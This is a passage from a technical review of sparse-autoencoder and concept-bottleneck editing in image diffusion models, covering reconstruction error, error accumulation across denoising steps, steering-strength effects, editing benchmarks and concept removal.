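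High explained variance can also be misleading, because the measure weights each direction by its variance and not by its effect on the picture. In FLUX.1, Shabalin and colleagues found that a few dozen directions accounted for most of the variance. Without a correction for this, their SAEs could explain more than 60 percent of the variance even though over 99 percent of the features never became active. To prevent this, they rescaled all directions to equal variance before training.

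### How an error grows over the denoising steps

A multi-step model applies the layer again at every step, and each step starts from the result of the one before. The sampler's update has the form

$$x_{t-1}=r_t\,x_t+c_t\,\epsilon,\qquad r_t=\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}/\alpha_t},\qquad c_t=\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}-r_t\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}.$$

Suppose the SAE's imperfect reconstruction changes the predicted noise by $e_t$. Let $d_t$ be the gap that has already opened between the image in progress and the one that the undisturbed model would have at that step. For small gaps,

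$$d_{t-1}\approx(r_t+c_tJ_t)\,d_t+c_t\,e_t,$$

where $J_t$ describes how the network's prediction responds to a small change in its input. Each step therefore adds a fresh error and also stretches or shrinks the old ones.

If the stretching is a constant factor and each of 50 steps adds an error of size 1 in the same direction, a factor of 1 gives a final gap of 50. A factor of 1.05 gives a gap of 209, and the error from the first step alone grows to almost 11. A factor of 0.95 gives a gap of only about 18, because the model nearly erases its early errors. The real factor depends on the step and on the kind of error. A denoising network should be good at removing deviations that look like noise, but there is no reason to expect it to remove one that looks like a slightly different garden.

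Classifier-free guidance can also enlarge the fresh errors. At the guidance scale of 7.5 that Tinaz and colleagues used, an error that occurs only in the pass with the prompt is multiplied by 8.5 in the guided prediction. A model that generates in one step, such as SDXL Turbo at its fastest setting, has no later steps in which errors could build up, so a reconstruction that does no harm there is weak evidence that it would do no harm in a 50-step model.

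Early disturbances change the final image most. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) generated images from 10,000 COCO prompts and switched off the most active SAE feature at a single point in generation. The final image changed by an LPIPS distance of 0.220 when they did this near the start, 0.020 in the middle and 0.002 near the end. Part of that hundredfold difference may come from the size of the disturbance, since the top feature covered 53 percent of the image near the start and 27 percent near the end.

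Tinaz and colleagues' SAEs happened to reconstruct best at the noisiest step, where errors have the most later steps to spread through. With 20 active features, the SAEs for the prompt-conditioned pass explained 61 to 65 percent of the variance at that step and 45 to 57 percent at the last step.

### Adding the error back

Adding the reconstruction error $h-\hat h$ back removes the loss in image quality caused by inserting the SAE, so generation doesn't diverge from the original model's over the denoising steps. Tinaz and colleagues edit activations this way because their SAEs can't reconstruct them perfectly.

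The drawback of adding the error back is that the picture no longer depends only on the features. Suppose the SAE registers the green of the dress at strength 1.5 when the true value is 2. It then reconstructs $(2,0,0.5)$ as $(1.5,0,0)$, leaving an error of $(0.5,0,0.5)$. Switching green off and setting red to 2 gives $(0,2,0)$ by replacement, but $(0.5,2,0.5)$ with the error added back. This keeps the sheen, but also a quarter of the green, even though the green feature is set to zero. The leftover green may not matter for recolouring, but it matters more to someone who wants to guarantee that a concept is absent.

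Adding the error term back also means that a clean unedited image is no longer evidence that the SAE reconstructs activations well. Even an SAE that always returned zero would leave the image unchanged, because the error term would then contain the whole activation.

Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) argue in *TIDE* that editing within the SAE avoids the out-of-distribution activations that direct changes can cause. This holds only as far as the decoder's outputs resemble real activations, because a reconstruction that always lacks some component is itself out of distribution. Huang and colleagues suggest rescaling an edited vector to its original length, which corrects its size but can't restore missing content.

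In a U-Net, even replacement doesn't force all the information through the features, because skip connections carry some of it around the edited block. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that this is one reason their layout edits needed large strengths. The bypass presumably also reduces the damage from a poor reconstruction. Tinaz and colleagues expect diffusion transformers, which have no such bypass, to solve this leakage.

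### Image-level evidence for SAEs

*TIDE* comes close to measuring the insertion cost in a transformer. Huang and colleagues trained SAEs on the 28 blocks of PixArt, a text-to-image diffusion transformer. Each SAE can use up to 73,728 features, and it scales and shifts its input according to the denoising step, because activations differ between noisy and clean steps. On data outside the training set, reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.964 with the original activations.

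An SAE's reconstruction can have high cosine similarity to the original activations while explaining none of their variance. If activations alternate between $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$ and the SAE always returns $(10,0)$, the cosine similarity is 0.995 and the explained variance is zero. A large constant component can keep cosine similarity high even when the reconstruction contains nothing specific to the image.

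Huang and colleagues also put the reconstructions into the network and found that the diffusion loss, the squared error of the predicted noise, was comparable to the original model's. This is better evidence than cosine similarity because it shows that the later layers can still use the reconstructions to predict noise. But the diffusion loss is computed on a real image with the right amount of noise added, and it tests only one prediction. During generation, each prediction builds on earlier, slightly wrong ones, so the loss doesn't measure the accumulation described above. Huang and colleagues infer that the reconstructions have "minimal impact" on image quality, but they report no FID, LPIPS or human ratings to confirm it.

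El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, generated images from reconstructed prompt embeddings in Stable Diffusion 3.5. They chose a list of concepts in advance, such as "blond hair" and "on horseback", represented each with ten numbers, and trained a decoder on about 1,500 prompts to rebuild the embedding from the concepts present. They then swapped the hair colour and looked at more than 50 images. The colour changed correctly in all of them, but the swaps sometimes altered other parts of the picture, and the researchers didn't score image quality.

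Shabalin and colleagues steer FLUX.1 by adding directions, as Tinaz and colleagues do with Stable Diffusion, so neither group had to generate images from plain reconstructions. The clearest sign that inserting an interpretable layer lowers image quality therefore remains the loss of aesthetic quality that Daujotas saw, but Daujotas was working with image embeddings outside the diffusion model.

Results from a different kind of autoencoder suggest that reconstruction error can be a poor guide to the loss in image quality. Latent diffusion models work on images compressed by an autoencoder, and *The limits of reconstruction fidelity and evaluation in medical image synthesis* (2026) compared ways of compressing them. Stronger compression raised the reconstruction error but lowered the average FID of generated images. Of 27 systems for CT scans, the one with the most accurate reconstructions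 came 22nd by FID. The mismatch was smaller for chest X-rays, where the most accurate system came third of 24. *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID* (2026) suggests testing decoded mixtures of compressed images instead, on the hypothesis that diffusion models generate by interpolating between training examples.

The analogy with SAEs is loose. Developers train the diffusion model after choosing the compression, so the model can adapt to it, but a frozen model can't adapt to an SAE inserted later. Running the reconstruction-only control on a few thousand images would provide direct evidence and take little compute.

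### Concept bottlenecks

The concept bottleneck generative model of Ismail and colleagues must be trained from scratch with the interpretable layer in place, using real images with concept labels. At this intermediate layer, the network predicts the probability that each named concept is present. In the usual form of this technique, it then mixes two learned vectors, one for the concept's presence and one for its absence, in proportion to that probability. The rest of the network generates the image from these mixtures and the unnamed channel. The whole network is trained together, so the ordinary generative objective continues to reward good images while the other objectives tie the layer to its concepts.

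Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, avoid both requirements. They cut a pretrained generator into two halves, $g_1$ and $g_2$, keep them frozen, and insert a small autoencoder between them. Its encoder $E$ turns the intermediate vector $w=g_1(z)$ into a concept vector $c$, and its decoder $D$ turns $c$ back into an approximation of $w$:

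$$c=E(w),\qquad w'=D(c),\qquad x'=g_2(w').$$

The concept vector has two scores for each yes-or-no concept, such as "smiling" and "not smiling", and 40 unnamed numbers. In the images that most strongly activated some of the unnamed numbers, the researchers recognised earrings and sunglasses, neither of which was a named concept.

Training uses three groups of losses:

- **Reconstruction.** The squared error between $w$ and $w'$, plus the squared error between the images that the generator makes from them.
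- **Concept alignment.** A separate classifier labels the generated image, and a cross-entropy loss pushes $c$ toward those labels.
- **Intervention.** The training procedure swaps a concept's scores and generates a new image. One loss requires the classifier to find the new concept in that image. Another passes the new intermediate vector through the encoder again and requires it to recover the new concept.

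A user can edit an image by swapping the scores in the same way. The paper also offers another method, which searches for a small change $\delta$ to the original vector $w$, moving no number by more than 0.1, such that the encoder outputs the desired concepts for $w+\delta$. Like an additive SAE edit, this keeps everything in $w$ that the concept vector fails to capture. Since this method doesn't need the decoder, Kulkarni and colleagues also trained a stand-alone encoder for it, which they call a concept controller.

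The published FIDs are for CelebA-HQ, a dataset of celebrity portraits, and StyleGAN2. StyleGAN2 is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a random vector into an image in a single pass, without denoising steps.

| | Ismail and colleagues | Post-hoc autoencoder | Concept controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.0 | 7.66 | 7.66 |
| Bottleneck inserted, nothing edited | 9.1 | 9.52 | – |
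| Edit through the bottleneck | – | 9.65 | – |
| Edit by optimization | – | 7.67 | 7.65 |
| Training time (GPU-hours) | 50 | 14 | 6 |

Inserting the post-hoc autoencoder without editing anything raises FID by 1.86, and editing through it adds only 0.13, so insertion accounts for 93 percent of the total increase. Representing faces with only eight concepts and 40 unnamed numbers could make them less realistic, less varied or both, and FID alone can't separate these effects.

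The bottleneck of Ismail and colleagues raised FID by only 0.1. Kulkarni and colleagues attribute this smaller increase to the generative losses used in its training, which their own method lacks. The comparison is rough because the two methods use different base models. The figures for the earlier bottleneck also come from its original paper, whose results Kulkarni and colleagues couldn't reproduce with the released code.

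Editing by optimization barely reduces image quality by this measure, even though it adds the target concept more often than editing through the bottleneck does. Kulkarni and colleagues measure this effect as steerability, the share of images without a concept in which a classifier finds the concept after the edit. On this StyleGAN2, steerability was 40.3 percent for edits through the bottleneck, 61.7 percent for optimization with the autoencoder's encoder, and 68.0 percent for optimization with the controller. When the researchers allowed larger changes to $w$, steerability rose, but so did FID, which indicates worse image quality. Steerability also doesn't measure side effects, such as a change in hair colour when the edit adds a smile.

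### Steerability against FID

Kulkarni and colleagues trained versions without some of the losses to find out what each one contributes. They did this with labels from CLIP, which needs only the concepts' names, and again with labels from classifiers trained on annotated photographs. All versions include the losses for concept alignment and reconstruction of $w$.

| Additional losses | Steerability, CLIP labels | FID, CLIP labels | Steerability, trained classifiers | FID, trained classifiers |
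|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 11.06 | 33.4% | 15.18 |
| Image reconstruction | 6.5% | 9.88 | 38.7% | 11.27 |
| Image reconstruction, new concept in image | 10.0% | 12.42 | 38.8% | 12.72 |
| Image reconstruction, new concept re-encoded | 13.0% | 13.62 | 37.0% | 18.57 |
| All three | 20.6% | 12.82 | 40.3% | 9.52 |

With CLIP labels, adding both intervention losses to image reconstruction raises steerability from 6.5 to 20.6 percent but worsens FID from 9.88 to 12.82. With better labels, the same addition improves both metrics, and the complete method has the highest steerability and the lowest FID. The difference may be because wrong labels force the decoder to make changes that don't correspond to anything in the images. If so, the trade-off with CLIP labels may reflect label quality more than a general conflict between control and fidelity.

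These FIDs don't transfer directly to diffusion models. Kulkarni and colleagues also inserted their autoencoder into DDPM, an early diffusion model, but published only steerability and concept accuracy there. On CelebA-HQ, steerability was 23.5 percent through the bottleneck, 50.5 percent with optimization and 56.7 percent with the controller, each lower than on StyleGAN2. The autoencoder also fitted DDPM less well, with an average training loss of 0.92 compared with 0.68 for StyleGAN2.

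The bottleneck could reduce image quality more in a diffusion model than in StyleGAN2, because errors can accumulate over steps. It could also reduce it less, because the researchers use it only in roughly the last 20 of 50 steps, once the images are clear enough for the encoder to recognise concepts. Much of the layout is settled by then, which limits the damage but also means that the bottleneck never controlled the layout. In their visual comparison on DDPM, optimization gave lower-quality images than editing through the bottleneck, the reverse of the StyleGAN2 result. The near-zero loss of quality (7.67 against 7.66) therefore shouldn't be assumed to hold for DDPM.

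### Does interpretability have to cost quality?

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between image quality and interpretability. A simple argument suggests that it is unavoidable. Let $A$ be the set of all models that a developer could train, and $S$ the subset that meets some standard of interpretability. Then

$$\max_{m\in S}Q(m)\;\le\;\max_{m\in A}Q(m).$$

The best model under a constraint can't be better than the best model without it. But this doesn't show that an interpretable model will produce worse images unless interpretability constrains the generator, the constraint excludes the best models, training finds the best model both with and without the constraint, and the best model by the training objective is also the best by the evaluation metric.

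The concept controller shows that interpretability needn't constrain the generator. It reads concepts from $w$ and can steer them, but it leaves the generator unchanged, so unedited images are identical to the original model's. However, it doesn't guarantee that the concepts it reads determine the image, so Kulkarni and colleagues don't count it as an inherently interpretable model. The argument therefore applies only under a stricter standard, which requires the image to depend on the interpretable layer. Even their bottleneck meets that standard only in part, because it includes 40 unnamed numbers.

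A constraint excludes the best models only if it is tight enough, and the limit on active features in SAEs clearly is. An SAE allowed 20 active features can produce any reconstruction that one allowed 10 can, and in all 18 of Tinaz and colleagues' comparisons, raising the limit from 10 to 20 increased explained variance by six to nine percentage points. This argument holds for reconstruction error because the SAEs were both trained and evaluated on it, but the images may not improve by a comparable amount. More active features may also make the SAE harder to interpret, as Shabalin and colleagues note. For concept bottlenecks, the increase of 0.1 reported by Ismail and colleagues suggests that a constraint with an unnamed channel can have almost no effect on image quality if the rest of the network trains around it.

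Training often fails to find the best model, and then a constraint can help. *Sparse-to-Sparse Training of Diffusion Models* (2025) trained networks with half of their weights at zero. On the full CelebA-HQ dataset, all three sparse versions scored better than the dense network, although the dense network could in principle have learned the same weights. The comparison is based on a single run, and sparse weights aren't necessarily interpretable, but it shows why the inequality doesn't predict the outcome of real training.

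Dombrowski, Reynaud and colleagues (2023) found both outcomes with one constraint in *Trade-offs in Fine-tuned Diffusion Models Between Accuracy and Interpretability*. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 with its text encoder either frozen or trainable. To measure interpretability, they tested whether the model's attention to a word, such as the name of a disease, fell on the right part of the image. Their score is the probability that a pixel inside the correct region receives more attention than one outside it, so random attention would score 50 percent.

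| Training images | Text encoder | FID | Localization score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Free to learn | 61.9 | 54% |
| Chest X-rays | Frozen | 75.5 | 79% |
| COCO photographs | Free to learn | 25.0 | 90.1% |
| COCO photographs | Frozen | 19.4 | 91.5% |

Freezing the encoder made the model more interpretable on both X-rays and COCO, but it worsened FID on X-rays and improved it on COCO. Training could have left an unfrozen encoder's weights unchanged, so the best possible model with a trainable encoder can't be worse than the best with a frozen one. Dombrowski and colleagues attribute the COCO result to the difficulty of learning the language and the images together, which is a failure of training rather than a limit on what the model could represent.

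FID computed with a network trained on X-rays was also better for the free encoder, at 7.7 against 10.1, so the gap isn't due to features unsuited to X-rays. Yet a disease classifier did about equally well on images from the two models, with average scores of 77.3 and 77.1 percent, and the frozen version did better on six of eight diseases. The frozen version's images may resemble real X-rays less but depict the requested diseases just as well.

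The free encoder also kept some information about location. In that model, attention for the end-of-text token often fell on the diseased region, while attention for the disease's name did not. A person reading the attention maps by word wouldn't look for the information there. The loss of interpretability was therefore partly due to how the network arranged its information, and a constraint might prevent that without removing anything the generator needs.

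Dombrowski and colleagues suggest that designing for interpretability could also improve generation. The COCO figures and the results for the six diseases support this only modestly, because some of the differences between diseases are under one percentage point. Freezing a text encoder is also a much milder constraint than forcing an image through named concepts. The researchers propose having medical experts rate the images to see whether FID or localization better predicts the experts' judgments.

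## How quality changes as a feature is turned up

Additive edits cause no loss of image quality at zero strength. All the loss comes from turning the feature up and depends on how far it is turned up, so measuring quality at only one strength gives little information about a method.

Surkov and colleagues preferred adding a feature to a transformer block's update over replacing the update with an SAE's reconstruction, because they had found that replacement alone changes the image. They tested this in one-step SDXL Turbo by replacing one block's update without editing any features. With 20 active features out of 5,120, the images were an LPIPS distance of 0.11 to 0.22 from the originals, depending on the block. Surkov and colleagues call these deviations minor, but such deviations would still make the effect of a weak edit harder to measure.

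### What the strength measures

The edit to the dress adds $\rho R_t u$ to each activation, where $u$ is the red direction, $R_t$ is the typical activation length at that layer and denoising step, and $\rho$ is the size of the push as a fraction of that length. Xu and colleagues compute $R_t$ as the root mean square length over 200 unedited images. Without this factor, adding the same vector could be a huge push at one step and a negligible one at another. For example, a vector of length 10 is a 50 percent push at a step where activations have a typical length of 20, but only a 10 percent push where they have a typical length of 100.

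If an activation has the typical length and is perpendicular to $u$, the push turns it through an angle of $\arctan\rho$ and stretches it by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\rho^2}$. Transformer blocks usually rescale their input to a standard length, which shrinks everything in the activation other than the push by that same factor.

| Strength | Turn | What remains of everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 9° | 99% |
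| 0.5 | 27° | 89% |
| 1.0 | 45° | 71% |
| 1.5 | 56° | 55% |

Xu and colleagues test ten strengths from 0.05 to 1.5. At 1.5, the next block would receive the folds and sheen of the dress at little more than half their usual level. Turning up red also weakens everything else, which is one way a high strength can ruin the fabric.

Papers define strength differently, so their values aren't comparable. In their painting tool, Surkov and colleagues give the absolute length of the vector they add, which is 240 in one example. In other experiments they multiply the feature's own activation, which has no effect where the feature is off. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, uses multiples of a feature's average activation.

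Even when strength is measured on a single scale, edits of equal strength can change an image by different amounts. In *ELROND*, Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) searched for directions in the text embedding of one word, such as "cat", that change how SDXL models draw it. For five words, these directions changed the image by an average DreamSim distance of 0.22 to 0.29, compared with 0.07 to 0.10 for random vectors of the same length.

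### Layer, region and steps

To find out how far a push spreads, Surkov and colleagues took images in which a feature was already active and turned it up in proportion to its activity at each position. They then compared pixels where the feature was strongly active with pixels where it was off. The inactive areas received no push, so any change there had spread through the network. The table gives the average pixel difference from the original, summed over the three colour channels, out of a possible 765. (The paper's caption lists the two areas in the opposite order, but this order fits its text.)

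| Block of SDXL Turbo | Active area, strength 5 → 10 | Inactive area, strength 5 → 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Composition (down.2.1) | 101 → 129 | 79 → 106 |
| Middle (mid.0) | 33 → 60 | 15 → 30 |
| Local detail (up.0.0) | 64 → 89 | 23 → 37 |
| Colour and style (up.0.1) | 69 → 99 | 22 → 35 |

A push in the composition block changes the rest of the picture almost as much as the area it was meant for. In the style block, the rest changes about a third as much, so recolouring is much safer there. A mask can't prevent this spread, because it only limits where the push is applied, and later layers can still carry the effect outside that area.

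In all four blocks, doubling the strength raised the change in the inactive area by a larger percentage than the change in the active area. In the style block, for example, the change rose by 59 percent in the inactive area and 44 percent in the active area. When the researchers turned features down, the pattern was mixed.

In the 25-step version of SDXL, turning a feature up at every step disturbed the picture most, and starting later kept more of the original. Style-block features took effect at later steps than composition features, so recolouring can probably start late.

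Xu and colleagues push features with constant strength at every step. When the same features from one of their SAEs were used in the slower SANA instead of SANA-Sprint, the LPIPS distance outside the edited region rose from 0.157 to 0.235, while the target gain fell from 0.032 to 0.029. More steps give a push more chances to spread, but the features came from SANA-Sprint and may fit SANA less well.

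### The shape of the curve

When a feature is turned up only slightly, the change in the picture and the target effect are both roughly proportional to the strength $\rho$. LPIPS squares the differences between feature vectors, so it grows with $\rho^2$. Doubling a very small strength therefore doubles the target effect and quadruples the LPIPS distance, though from a tiny starting value.

At some point the dress is as red as it can get, and extra strength only damages the picture. The LPIPS distance keeps rising until the picture differs from the original about as much as an unrelated one would. In Xu and colleagues' example, the effect had already leveled off, so doubling the strength caused more change outside the target area but no extra gain.

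Skierś and colleagues looked for a strength at which steering breaks down but found none. They added a mixture of three randomly chosen directions to the embedding of the word "monster", varied the strength from 1 to 100, and generated 2,000 images at each setting. The images became steadily more varied as the strength increased. Their CLIP score against the prompt hardly changed below a strength of 10 and then declined smoothly. At 100 it was 0.235 for directions found with an SAE and 0.231 for directions found with principal component analysis (PCA). They settled on a strength of 40 for most words, a value they describe as reasonable rather than optimal.

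A smooth average doesn't show that individual images degrade smoothly. Suppose each image keeps a score of $s$ until the strength $\lambda$ reaches that image's own breaking point $\tau$, and then drops abruptly by $\Delta$. The average score is

$$\bar{s}(\lambda) = s - \Delta\cdot P(\tau\le\lambda).$$

If the strengths at which images break are spread evenly between 10 and 100, the average stays flat up to 10 and then falls in a straight line. That looks much like the curve Skierś and colleagues describe, even though each image breaks suddenly. Their two scores can't distinguish sudden breaks from gradual decline, because CLIP is poor at detecting artifacts and images ruined in different ways also count as more varied. A plot of the artifact rate against strength, ideally for more than one word, would be more informative.

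### Moving features between two pictures

RIEBench, the benchmark of Surkov and colleagues, tests edits by moving features from one picture into another. In one example, SDXL Turbo draws a big-eyed bunny and a big-eyed pig from the same starting noise, with prompts that differ only in the animal. A segmentation model outlines the animal in each picture. The method then ranks features by

$$\gamma_i=\frac{s_i^{\text{pig}}}{\sum_j s_j^{\text{pig}}}-\frac{s_i^{\text{bunny}}}{\sum_j s_j^{\text{bunny}}},$$

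where $s_i$ is the average activation of feature $i$ inside the outline. A feature ranks high if it takes up a larger share of the activity in the pig than in the bunny.

Finally, the model generates an image from the bunny prompt again, starting from the same noise. This time the method adds the top-ranked features where the pig was and subtracts the bottom-ranked ones where the bunny was. Varying the number of features and their strength gives a set of results for each method, so the comparison doesn't depend on one setting.

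The prompts come from an older editing benchmark, PIEBench, and cover nine kinds of edit: changing, adding or deleting an object, and changing content, pose, colour, material, background or style. Surkov and colleagues checked the first 50 examples of each kind and kept those in which both pictures showed the right things and the outlines were accurate. This left 20 to 47 examples per kind, 296 in total. The filter keeps segmentation errors out of the results, but it also removes scenes that the model draws poorly.

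The paper compares SAE features with changing individual neurons (51,200 per block) and with plain activation steering, which adds the block's entire update from the pig and subtracts the one from the bunny. At a given LPIPS distance from the original, SAE features gave a higher CLIP similarity to the edit prompt for every kind of edit except deletion. The paper plots these results without listing values, so it's hard to say how large the advantage is.

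It probably comes from leaving features out. Moving all the features at strength 1 adds the SAE's reconstruction of the pig's update and subtracts its reconstruction of the bunny's. Apart from reconstruction error, this is the same as plain steering, which Surkov and colleagues also found highly effective. The SAE adds the option to move only the features that matter most.

RIEBench has no measure of fidelity, so two methods with the same scores could differ in how many blotches they cause. Its LPIPS distance also covers the whole image, including the intended change.

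### Why deletion fails

One deletion example shows a lion in a suit, sitting at a table with a laptop. To delete the laptop, the method compares the features inside the laptop's outline with those in the rest of the picture. Inside that outline, it then subtracts the laptop's features and adds background features. The laptop often reappears elsewhere on the table.

This probably happens because the prompt still includes a laptop. Every image position draws on the prompt through cross-attention, and the edit suppresses the laptop only where it used to be, so the model can still draw one next to that spot. If this is right, increasing the edit's strength won't help, because it will only suppress the laptop more thoroughly in the same spot. The edit would have to act on the whole image or on the prompt as well.

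### One feature at a time

Xu and colleagues' benchmark has 1,000 cases covering 100 target concepts, divided equally among colour, material, pattern, local appearance, and state or shape. Each concept has ten prompts. Five don't specify the attribute, and five ask for a competing one, such as "green dress" when the target is "red dress".

The researchers measure the target effect by cropping the picture around the object and computing the crop's similarity to the target phrase with SigLIP 2, a model similar to CLIP. The gain is the increase in similarity over the same crop of the unedited image. For side effects, they widen the object's mask by 12 pixels and average LPIPS over everything outside it to get the outside change. Each table cell gives the gain, then the outside change.

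| Edit | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt | SANA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten prompt | 0.038; 0.393 | 0.036; 0.290 | 0.039; 0.421 |
| Dense direction | 0.039; 0.147 | 0.029; 0.060 | 0.035; 0.219 |
| Single feature, from the SAE with the highest gain | 0.033; 0.166 | 0.023; 0.054 | 0.030; 0.242 |

The dense direction is the difference between the two prompts' activations on the object, so finding it requires generating the red dress first. Searching for a single feature requires only text and a prepared index of image patches.

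Both kinds of steering change the surroundings far less than rewriting the prompt does, partly because the mask limits the steering to the object, while new words in the prompt affect every position.

On both SANA-Sprint and SANA, the single feature has a smaller gain than the dense direction and a larger outside change, so it is the worse edit on these averages. It still achieves 86 percent of the dense direction's gain on both models, and a person can inspect it. On Nitro, its gain and outside change are both lower, so the averages can't rank the two edits. Across all three models, colours and patterns were relatively easy to change with one feature, and changes of state, such as opening an umbrella, were harder.

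A feature that matches the words better doesn't necessarily disturb the picture less. Subtracting "dress" from "red dress" before the search raised the average gain for all 15 SAEs on every model. The outside change fell for 8 of the 15 on SANA-Sprint and 14 on Nitro, but rose for all 15 on SANA. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because the search selects features by what activates them, while side effects depend on what a feature's direction does when added.

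The search can also fail because the SAE has too few features to choose from, and a high explained variance doesn't rule this out. One of the 150 SAEs had an explained variance of 0.9997 but used only about 280 of its 18,432 features (1.5 percent). It was trained on an early layer of Nitro and wasn't included in the steering tests, which used a middle layer. Among the SAEs in those tests, the three with the fewest searchable features always had the smallest gains.

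For two of the three types of SAE, setting the decoder's offset to the centre of the activations before training made 1.8 to 4.4 times as many features searchable and increased the gain in 22 of 24 comparisons. Having still more searchable features didn't reliably increase the gain. Among the other 12 SAEs on Nitro, those with more searchable features tended to have smaller gains.

### Choosing the best strength for each picture

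The steering results in the table above use the best of ten strengths for each picture, and Xu and colleagues choose it with the same SigLIP 2 score they report. This inflates the gain. Suppose a direction does nothing useful, and the score varies at random from one strength to the next with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the ten scores are independent, the highest will average $1.54\,\sigma$ above their mean. Neighbouring strengths give similar pictures, so the real inflation is smaller, but a useless direction would still appear to work a little. Testing a random direction at the same ten strengths would measure this inflation, but the benchmark doesn't include such a test.

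The average also describes a user who finds the ideal setting for every picture. Here are two pictures with invented gains:

| Strength | Picture A | Picture B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| 0.30 | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.0275 |
| 0.50 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.025 |
| Best for each picture | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

Someone who has to choose one strength for both pictures gets at most 0.0275, about 30 percent less than the reported 0.040.

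The same rule tends to exaggerate the damage, because it allows twice as much outside change for an improvement of only 0.0001 in the gain.

The comparison between a single feature and the dense direction is less affected, because both get the same ten tries. A rewritten prompt has no strength to adjust and gets only one try, so its gain isn't inflated in the same way. A fairer procedure would choose one strength on a separate set of prompts and report both scores on the rest. If the strength has to vary by picture, using the weakest one that reaches, say, 95 percent of the best gain would avoid most of the unnecessary damage.

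### Setting the strength automatically

Searching for a strength by hand is slow, and two methods from 2026 automate it. *Sparse Relaxed-Lasso Steering*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, works on the text encoder and chooses both the features and their strengths. It uses the Lasso, a standard technique for building a target direction $d$ from as few pieces as possible. In its general form, the Lasso finds the coefficients $c$ that minimise

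$$\|d-W_{\text{dec}}\,c\|^2+\mu\sum_i|c_i|.$$

The penalty $\mu$ sets most coefficients to zero, but it also shrinks the rest. If the feature directions are perpendicular and have length one, the penalty moves every coefficient toward zero by $\mu/2$, stopping at zero. With $\mu=1$, coefficients of 2 and 0.3 become 1.5 and 0. The second feature drops out, as intended, but the edit is a quarter too weak on the first. The method therefore keeps the selected features and re-estimates their coefficients with a milder penalty.

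It then sets the overall strength by Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to choose the next strength to try and stops after a fixed number of tries. The paper reports that its method balances target effect, preservation and quality better than competing methods do. As with any search over strengths, the result is more convincing if it also holds on a score that the search didn't optimize.

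Baker's method searches for the strength of an edit without generating any images. It trains a linear classifier to tell activations inside a concept's outline from those outside it. To insert a sandwich into a picture of bears, it adds the sandwich features to the bears' stored activations and looks for the weakest strength at which the classifier labels 95 percent of them as sandwich. This takes about 104 billion arithmetic operations per concept. Searching for a removal strength by generating images takes about 30.6 quadrillion, nearly 300,000 times as many.

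A linear classifier's score keeps rising as an activation moves further in the right direction. This is a weakness because the classifier labels both an ordinary sandwich activation and one ten times too long as sandwiches, though later layers may respond to the two very differently.

Baker's results also show how much a comparison can depend on how far a feature is turned up. The next table gives the Editing Precision Ratio for features selected in three ways. This ratio is the change in the target concept divided by the average change in the other concepts.

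| How the strength was chosen | Baker's features | SAeUron's features | Adaptive thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier test for insertion | 1.99 | 2.59 | 2.48 |
| Classifier test for removal, sign reversed | 1.57 | 1.40 | 1.76 |
| Image search for removal, sign reversed | 2.64 | 2.48 | 2.52 |

Each method of selecting features ranks first in one row. The first two rows use the same features, so a ranking from either row alone would partly reflect how the strength was chosen. The ratio also doesn't measure realism, and Baker reports FID only for removal, so it's unclear which of these strengths gives the best-looking insertions.

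### Claims that steering does no visible harm

Papers on steering often describe the rest of the picture as intact. Surkov and colleagues write that local edits in the style block leave it "largely unchanged", and their pixel measurements support this. The inactive area changed by 22 to 35 out of 765, less than the 40 they measured when they only replaced the block's update with an SAE's reconstruction (using 10 active features). The claim wouldn't hold for the composition block, and it doesn't hold for SANA in Xu and colleagues' benchmark, where the strengths with the largest gains change the surroundings by an LPIPS of about 0.23 to 0.25.

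*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) concludes that editing SAE features in the text encoder can robustly steer a diffusion model. The paper tests 100 pairs of prompts and attributes, such as "elderly" or "neon", on Stable Diffusion. Steering lowered the images' CLIP similarity to the original prompt from 0.264 to 0.216. The steered images were slightly more similar to the prompt with the attribute added, at 0.228, and the paper takes this as evidence that steering works.

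That comparison lacks a baseline score for how well the unsteered images match the prompt with the attribute added. If that score is above 0.228, steering moved the images away from both versions of the prompt. The fall from 0.264 to 0.216 is four times the difference that counts as success. Some of the fall may be intended, since a neon version of a scene can match the original prompt less well, but some probably reflects lost content. Olson and colleagues found Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has three text encoders, substantially harder to steer.

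Skierś and colleagues tested image quality most directly. Forty people compared steered images with unsteered ones, and the result for fidelity was statistically indistinguishable from a tie. The researchers interpreted this as no loss of quality, but a small study can miss a modest loss. For the SAE directions, a vision-language model rated artifacts in 300 pairs of images at an average of 1.10 out of 5, where 1 is best.

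At the usual strength, a typical picture probably looks clean. But the average would also be 1.10 if one pair in 40 received the worst possible rating and the rest were perfect. The paper's examples of failure include directions that produce chaotic textures, and strong pushes on one subject that alter another in the same scene.

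## What removing a concept does to the picture

To remove a concept, an edit has to override a prompt that includes it. SAE methods usually do this by pushing the concept's features far below zero, which often badly degrades the image. The edit can also degrade images for other prompts, so a model that no longer draws horses may draw dogs poorly.

### UnlearnCanvas and its three accuracies

Much of the evidence comes from one benchmark, *UnlearnCanvas*. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) took 20 photographs of each of 20 kinds of object, such as horses, towers and sandwiches, and used a commercial service to redraw each one in 60 artistic styles. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the results and trained classifiers to recognise the objects and styles. Later papers mostly test 50 of the styles, with prompts like "An image of horses in Cubism style".

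Suppose a method has removed horses. The benchmark then computes three accuracies:

- Target removed: the share of images from horse prompts that the classifier does not label as horses.
- Same-domain concepts kept: the share of images from prompts for the other 19 objects in which the classifier finds the right object.
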